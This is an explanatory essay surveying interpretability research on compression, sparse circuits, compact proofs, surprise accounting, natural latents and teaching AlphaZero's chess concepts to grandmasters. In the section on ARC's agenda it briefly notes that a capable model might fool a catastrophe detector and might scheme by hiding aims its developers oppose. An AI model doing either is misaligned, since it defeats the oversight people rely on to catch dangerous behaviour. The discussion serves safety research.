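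Counting components can also miss complexity in the connections between them. Researchers have found this problem in *tensor networks*, which are diagrams of arrays of numbers combined by multiplication and addition. To simplify one, they can use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and discard the smallest pieces. The network then has fewer nodes, but the remaining ones tend to connect to nearly everything in the next layer, which makes it hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones.

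For example, suppose each of 100 nodes reads from three of 100 earlier nodes. With 8 bits for each weight and 7 bits to identify the earlier node, the 300 connections take 4,500 bits. If a simplification leaves 20 nodes in each layer, all connected to one another, the 400 connections take 3,200 bits because the description doesn't need to specify where each one goes. The description is shorter, but explaining a node now involves 20 earlier nodes instead of three. Rotating the axes can remove some connections, but singular value decomposition requires directions at right angles, which limits how far one can reduce nodes and connections together.

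### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuits that carried out 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss when every other node was frozen at its average activation. A node was a single neuron or channel that carries information, and an edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. The score was the geometric mean of the number of edges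 across the tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the network depended on them.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the matching closing mark. A reader can follow this easily, but the circuit's main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges.

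Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Nodes with several meanings still appeared in more complex tasks.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but also worse predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. The researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

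Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. It also lengthens the description of the network, because each nonzero weight takes more bits to locate, about 3.3 more if there are ten times as many possible positions. The wider model is a new network, not a refinement of the old one, but the result still shows that a network with a longer description can have smaller circuits for its tasks.

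*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the remaining weights have clear meanings outside the chosen tasks. The researchers removed individual weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when each weight matters, such as after a particular kind of word. The researchers tested each weight's best rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and no more than 25% in the second.

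| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The rules are also incomplete explanations, since they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

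### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed evaluating an explanation of a network by how much it shortens a proof that the network performs well. This measure needs no human judges, and *Evaluating Explanations* points out that it can test an explanation of a network's mechanism regardless of which method produced the explanation.

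The team trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

A shorter proof has to use the network's structure. Each network gives larger numbers more attention, then copies the number that gets the most. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore group the inputs and check only the worst case in each group. This gives a looser guarantee, because the worst case may be much worse than a typical one.

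The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies based on different amounts of understanding of the network. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee. They measured how much a proof left unexplained by counting the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were correct.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
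|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Analyse the network's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group cases by the size of the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify how attention is calculated | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained.

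Unlike description length, proof length includes the work of deriving consequences from an explanation. However, it measures that work in computer steps, and a person might be unable to follow even a short calculation with large matrices.

More faithful explanations also tend to give better guarantees. Some proofs treated the part of the network that assigns attention as a matrix of rank one, which is almost true because its largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. The closer a network was to this simplification, the better the guarantee, even among proofs of the same length. The relationship was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

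Knowing how parts interact can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof much. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10, so their total effect is always zero. A proof that considers the parts separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10. A technique that avoids this kind of error raised the guarantee of the third proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

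The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. A proof must allow for the worst way they could combine, even if they nearly always cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they cancel. If so, a short explanation could be nearly right and still give a useless guarantee.

Later work has tried to automate the proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a *crosscoder*, which resembles an SAE but uses a single set of features to reconstruct several layers. The guarantees from these proofs are still too weak to be useful for a whole model. One source of error is that several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved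 63% of the reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty made the features easier to consider one at a time, but strong penalties made the reconstruction worse.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies verification to the search for circuits. Its algorithms can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the network across a continuous range of inputs, and that it is minimal in one of several senses. The minimality guarantee would help with searches like that of Gao and colleagues, which left unnecessary nodes that they had to remove by hand.

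### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It studies *heuristic explanations* instead, in which one assumes there is no hidden structure until somebody points some out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the best guess if one knows of no pattern in them.

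ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, gives a way to score such explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the bits needed to state the facts in the explanation, such as which of two kinds of gate a circuit contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we know those facts. Both are in bits, so we can add them directly, whereas proof length and guaranteed accuracy have different units.

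ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
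| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

In the second row, an OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs still carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. In the last row, no surprise remains, because the gates match so that one half always gives the opposite answer to the other, and one of them must be TRUE.

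The third row shows how a search for short explanations can fail. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more. If the description had been one bit longer, the total would have risen, and a method that accepted only improvements would have stopped before reaching the 23-bit explanation, which depends on that pattern.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it requires an explanation of the circuit and not just of its outputs. The program "always print TRUE" describes all 256 outputs in very few bits but does not explain why this particular circuit produces them. As with any code, the score depends on judgments about what to expect. For example, counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that an AND gate was equally likely.

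ARC's *AlgZoo*, from 2026, applies the method to trained networks. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to produce it. One ten-parameter network compares two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between the resulting coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. ARC thinks this explanation plausibly meets the standard.

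The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put a lot of work into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers could label some of its neurons, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far, and they used the same idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy. But they could not account for most of the trained network's neurons or turn what they knew into a good estimate of its accuracy. A person can therefore learn something useful from an explanation that is far from complete by this measure.

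### Does a person need to read the explanation?

If such small networks are already this difficult, a full explanation of a large one may be too hard for anyone to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. It would be written in a formal language and might be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network.

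For example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million tests and multiply them. ARC expects real networks to have much more complicated structure, which an algorithm could exploit even if nobody could understand it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) likewise proposes using such arguments for properties that have no compact explanation people can understand.

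If an algorithm, rather than a person, used the explanation, representation complexity and interpretation complexity would also no longer conflict, because nobody would need a glossary. The explanation would only have to be short enough for the algorithm to use.

The objection is that people still have to choose the questions and act on the answers. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, somebody must first build a detector that recognises one, and ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model might fool the detector. An explanation optimised to account for a model's performance might also miss behaviour that doesn't affect performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this concern about scheming, in which a model hides aims that its developers would oppose. A researcher who had returned to ARC later commented on the post that, in 2026, they had much clearer answers to most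 of its questions.

A readable explanation can also suggest questions that an estimate of the model's overall accuracy would not. Gao and colleagues found that their model counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability.

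How readable an explanation needs to be therefore depends on its use. Bushnaq and colleagues tried using one to edit their model. They found a subcomponent that helps predict emoticons and rewrote it by hand so that the model would end them with the letter "o". Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the data more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did better on both counts. They chose a favourable case, so this is only modest evidence that understanding a component helps when there are few examples to train on.

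## When compression and interpretability align

Compressing images of handwritten digits produced recognizable pen strokes. But training SAEs for sparsity produced a dictionary entry for words starting with S that did not activate on "short". Gauderis and colleagues describe a property of the code that would rule out this kind of failure.

### Comonotonic codes

A code is *comonotonic* if a shorter description never goes with a harder interpretation. If a refinement changes L_rep to L_rep′ and L_int to L_int′, the condition is:

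if L_rep′ ≤ L_rep, then L_int′ ≤ L_int.

Under such a code, every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion. The proof takes two lines:

1. A compressive refinement has L_rep′ ≤ L_rep, so the condition gives L_int′ ≤ L_int.
2. Therefore L_rep − L_rep′ ≥ 0 ≥ L_int′ − L_int, which is the parsimony criterion.

The theorem's conclusion is already contained in its condition. To check the condition, a researcher would have to know how L_int ranks the decompositions, and representation complexity was supposed to make that unnecessary. A researcher who knew the ranking could build a comonotonic code by setting each decomposition's code length to the length of its glossary in bits plus a constant. But finding the shortest description would then require finding the shortest glossary, which nobody knows how to do automatically. L_rep also has to be a sum of separate terms for the wiring and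 each component, whereas one line of a glossary can cover many components, such as seven features for the days of the week.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. A refinement that saves 80 bits and adds 30 bits to the glossary meets the parsimony criterion but violates the condition. Ties also violate it, because it requires decompositions of equal length to have equally long glossaries. The billions of ways to arrange the loan-approval gates all have the same L_rep, but only a few have wires that a reader could easily name.

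Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code they used for the animal-and-colour classifier is not comonotonic. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to their worked example, and their conclusion depends on the separate assertion that the last step doesn't lengthen the glossary.

A looser, more realistic condition would be that L_int stays within e bits of some increasing function of L_rep. A compressive refinement cannot raise the value of that function, and the errors before and after add up to at most 2e, so the glossary grows by at most 2e bits. Any refinement that saves at least 2e bits therefore meets the criterion. The classifier's last step saved 80 bits, so it would meet the criterion if e were at most 40 bits, which is only five letters of glossary.

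### Pricing components by how readable they look

Choosing a code amounts to choosing a probability distribution, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest a distribution that favours properties people tend to find readable: sparsity, low dimensionality and hierarchy. A sparse code uses few bits for zeros. A low-dimensional code gives short descriptions to matrices that use only a few directions. A hierarchical code encodes "bird" only after it has encoded "animal".

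The classifier shows how much depends on the details of the code. The original code uses 8 bits for every weight. A simple sparse code would use 1 bit for each zero and 9 bits for any other weight, which amounts to assuming that half of the weights are zero. The table assumes that the eight weights cut in the last step were zeros, and again counts 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Decomposition | L_rep, 8 bits for every weight | L_rep, cheap zeros |
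|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,096 | 1,328 |
| Entangled | 1,824 | 1,968 |
| Refined | 1,744 | 1,944 |
| Merged | 1,136 | 1,264 |

When zeros take few bits to encode, the dense box has a shorter description than the refined version, so splitting it into separate pathways no longer counts as compression. The new ranking is not obviously wrong, because the zeros in the dense box already show which inputs do not affect each score. But two reasonable codes rank the two versions differently, and only a reader could judge whether the split helps.

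Counting parts gives another ranking. The dense version has the fewest boxes, but the merged version takes the fewest bits under both codes. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the number of bits and Kolmogorov complexity) and warns that they may rank explanations differently.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest a *luckiness function* for researchers who hope that networks are interpretable but may not believe it. Grünwald and Roos describe this device in their 2019 review of the MDL principle. It gives shorter codes to the models the researcher would be lucky to find, while limiting the loss if none of them fits. Unlike a prior, it does not represent how probable each model is.

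Suppose a sender has to transmit 256 weights and uses a one-bit flag to indicate whether the sparse code or the original one follows. If half of the weights are zero, the sender chooses the sparse code and the message takes 1,281 bits instead of 2,048. If none are zero, the sender chooses the original code and the message takes 2,049 bits. The sender never has to estimate the probability of sparsity, and the message is never more than one bit longer than it would be with the original code alone. However, this guarantee covers only the length of the message, and a short description can still be made of parts that a reader can't understand.

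### The argument from explanatory optimism

Why expect any such code to come close to being comonotonic? Gauderis and colleagues rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A network that performs well relies on regularities in its data.
2. Compression isolates those regularities.
3. The regularities match concepts that people have or can learn.

The third premise is a version of *explanatory optimism*, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formulate in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Ayonrinde also worked on the paper by Gauderis and colleagues.) In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to how an intelligence behaves, as long as the intelligence's implicit knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either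 form is true, and they leave open what an explanatory complexity class is and how to measure "most". They argue that the weak form must hold for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, which is a reason to investigate the conjecture but isn't evidence for it.

The first premise is the safest, because good performance on new inputs requires some regularity that the old and new inputs share. Networks trained on randomly labelled data can memorise the labels, but they cannot predict new ones because there is no pattern to learn. But the regularity may be very narrow. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, studies a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2750. The network plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which has the same pieces and strategic principles but shuffles the back row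 at the start. A faithful account of this network might have to list many patterns that hold only in familiar positions.

Language models also perform well in part because they store facts that no general rule predicts, such as the capitals of countries. Each fact is easy to understand, but there are too many for a short explanation to cover.

The objection to the second premise is that compression isolates whatever has the shortest description in a given code, as with the zip file. The choice of error measure matters just as much. If a researcher accepts one wrong answer in 100, a compressed description could leave out 100 separate behaviours that each affect one input in 10,000, possibly including those the researcher most needs to know about. Gauderis and colleagues allow for error measures that give particular inputs more weight, but the researcher has to know which inputs those are.

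Careful researchers can also find different regularities in the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid.

The best evidence against the third premise is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but a classifier mistook a dog, for example, for a cat. They relabelled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new classifier recognised animals in unaltered pictures far more often than chance. The altered pictures must therefore have contained faint patterns that really do go with cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features* because tiny changes to an image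 can reverse them. They are regularities that help the network perform well, and a good compressor would keep them, but they match no concept that people use.

The strong form of the conjecture is hard to refute because people might still learn such features with the unlimited time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools that Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow. They also compare human understanding to a Turing machine that can simulate any other. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out all the arithmetic in a network, but hardly anyone would call that understanding. The conjecture is useful for interpretability only if it limits the reader's time and memory, and nobody has yet stated a version that does.

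Even the weak form can be read in two ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a claim about most of a network's behaviour, measured for example by the share of variance explained. Gauderis and colleagues apply it to the behaviour that matters most, meaning what remains after lossy compression. A network could satisfy the first reading but not the second if people understood 95% of the variance but the remaining 5% included its most consequential decisions.

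Gauderis and colleagues point out that their formal results don't depend on the conjecture. They argue that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, no refinement will succeed under a comonotonic code, and the failure will show this. But a search can also fail because it wasn't good enough. And if the code only approximates comonotonicity, a search may succeed and return a decomposition that is shorter but harder to read.

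### Natural latents

One way to make the third premise more precise is to ask when two minds that make the same predictions must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or *latents*, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. The theorem uses three conditions:

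- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** given an agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very close to being one. It can be measured from either of two distant regions, and once it is known, the details of one region give practically no further information about the other.

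Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the observations and that both their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The argument runs in both directions:

1. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain enough information to determine it. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.
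2. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could equally use X₂. A guarantee that covers both choices requires that X₁ alone and X₂ alone determine Alice's latent, which is redundancy.

If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent on average, so knowing the bias must leave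 at most about 0.12 bits.

Compression and translatability provably go together in this case. Every other mediating latent determines the natural one, so none of them can take fewer bits on average. An agent looking for the most compact explanation of how X₁ and X₂ are connected would therefore find the natural latent, if one existed. Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect systems with limited bandwidth to converge on natural latents.

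Often no natural latent exists. Suppose two unreliable sensors each report rain half the time and agree on 80% of days. Any quantity that can be determined with certainty from either report alone must be the same for all four combinations of reports, so it gives no information about rain and cannot explain why the sensors tend to agree. Using the first sensor's report as an approximate latent doesn't help, because the second sensor leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, and the theorem therefore allows an error of 1.44 bits in a concept that contains only one bit. Combining many observations works better. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500, because each batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias and a single roll does not.

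The theorem's main limitation for interpretability is that it guarantees a translation but not a short or usable one. Computing Alice's latent from Bob's might be as hard as breaking a cipher. The direction of translation also depends on whose latents are natural. If the human concept is natural, the theorem implies that it is present in the network's variables, which may also contain much that people have no concept for. Translating the network's concepts into human terms requires the network's latents to be natural. Finally, the theorem assumes that both sides make the same predictions. A network that predicts better than people do violates this assumption in the cases where we would most expect it to have unfamiliar concepts.

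### Do networks and people converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world into much the same things as the adults who teach them. Researchers can successfully merge different neural networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely arrive at the same representations. But networks could share features that people lack, including faint image patterns like those in the cat and dog pictures.

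Chess allows a more direct comparison, because people have named its concepts over centuries. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human concepts from its network, although it was trained without human games and was not rewarded for playing like a person. Many of these concepts became readable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This is good evidence that the game itself favours some of the concepts people use. It is weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play those concepts explain, since probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

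The Chess960 study suggests the opposite. Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and secure squares for knights. In the early layers, their best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, not much better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the network's winning representations diverge from human ones.

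That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early layers are close to a plain description of the board, so a probe may be computing the concept itself. Late layers only have to produce a move and can discard information they have already used. The most flexible probe also did worse than the simpler ones, which suggests it had too little data. Probes trained on ordinary chess also lost accuracy on Chess960 positions, but the best method lost only 4 to 11 percentage points.

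Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that the gap between human and machine concepts will not close by itself. They accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen again once machines surpass people, because those machines can do things that nobody yet knows how to do.

### Teaching concepts to grandmasters

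The length of a glossary depends on the reader, so teaching the reader is another way to shorten it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), four current or former world chess champions tried to learn concepts taken from AlphaZero.

Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the sparsest direction along which the preferred line always scored at least as high. If v is the direction, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same point in the better and worse lines, the problem is to

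minimise the sum of the absolute entries of v, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

They then applied two filters, which together removed more than 98% of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that were easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

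Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
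| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero moved it to a more aggressive square first, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour works because the advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king enough for White to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

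Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply one of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests. There was also no control group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They did run a control with an earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved considerably less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

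The study is the best evidence so far that people can learn new concepts from a network. It doesn't show what share of a network's concepts people could learn, because the filters had removed nearly all of them and the grandmasters who took part were among the strongest players alive. The researchers didn't write a glossary, and they found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. They described one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. The grandmasters learned from examples instead, which required little written explanation but took up experts' time.

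### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for concepts that networks have and people lack. They compare these to words such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which English speakers need a phrase to explain. A good new word is general enough for people to use often and specific enough to be informative. It also has to name something the learner can grasp, which is why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's concepts to champions first.

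Like any name, the name of a new concept shortens explanations only when it is reused. The first glossary is no shorter, because it still has to contain the definition, and new names slowed readers down in the experiments with imaginary aliens. But once people have learned the concept, later glossaries can leave the definition out. Teaching new concepts is therefore worthwhile only if the same concepts appear in many explanations or many networks, which depends on how far networks converge.

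New words may also prevent mistakes. Researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have preferred a new word, to remind people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has examined. But a new word doesn't explain what it refers to, so even a short glossary of such words could be useless.

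Hewitt and colleagues also teach language models new words by adding each word to the model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. One such word controls the length of answers, and another controls their variety. A third stands for what the model rates as a good answer, so people can study what the model produces when a prompt contains that word.

### When the reader is an AI model

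If an AI model reads the decomposition, researchers could estimate interpretation complexity without human judgments by finding the shortest glossary that lets the model predict what each component does to within a set tolerance. A model can also keep track of far more components at once than a person can, so a description that overwhelms a person might work well for a model.

People would still need a translation from the model's terms into their own. Up to a constant, the two stages give

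L_int for a person ≤ L_int for the model + L(translation from the model's terms to the person's).

Reducing representation complexity helps only if interpretation complexity also stays low. In the extreme case, the interpreter is the network itself, so every component is already one of its own concepts and the glossary is almost empty. The whole difficulty is then in translating those concepts into human terms.

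*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) gives a small example of how the translation can go wrong. The researchers trained a new word that made the language model Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack". Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but the word influenced the model when the researchers put it in a prompt. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*. If researchers chose glossary entries purely by how well a model could use them, many entries might score well but mislead human readers in this way.

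A model can also substitute for human readers, as the earlier version of AlphaZero did when it filtered concepts for the grandmasters. The grandmasters got better at most of the concepts it had learned, but they never saw the ones it had failed to learn, so we don't know whether this filter predicts what people can learn.

### The conditions and their support

A shorter description should also be easier to interpret under any of the first four conditions below. The last two would make the result more widely useful.

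| Condition | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The code is comonotonic | Proved, almost by definition | How to build such a code without already knowing which decompositions are easy to interpret |
| L_int follows a rising function of L_rep to within e bits, and the refinement saves at least 2e | Proved | How large e is for any real code and reader |
| The person and the network make the same predictions, and both use natural latents | Proved that each one's concepts determine the other's | Whether the translation is short, and whether a network's components are natural latents |
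| The code favours parts that match concepts the reader already has | Supported in particular cases, such as pen strokes and character counts | Which properties to favour in general; independent additivity and linear maps help but are not enough |
| Readers can learn the concepts they lack | Supported for a few selected chess concepts and four exceptional players | Ordinary readers, other subjects and the concepts that the filters removed |
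| People can understand most of what matters in a capable network | Conjectured | A precise statement that limits the reader's time and memory |
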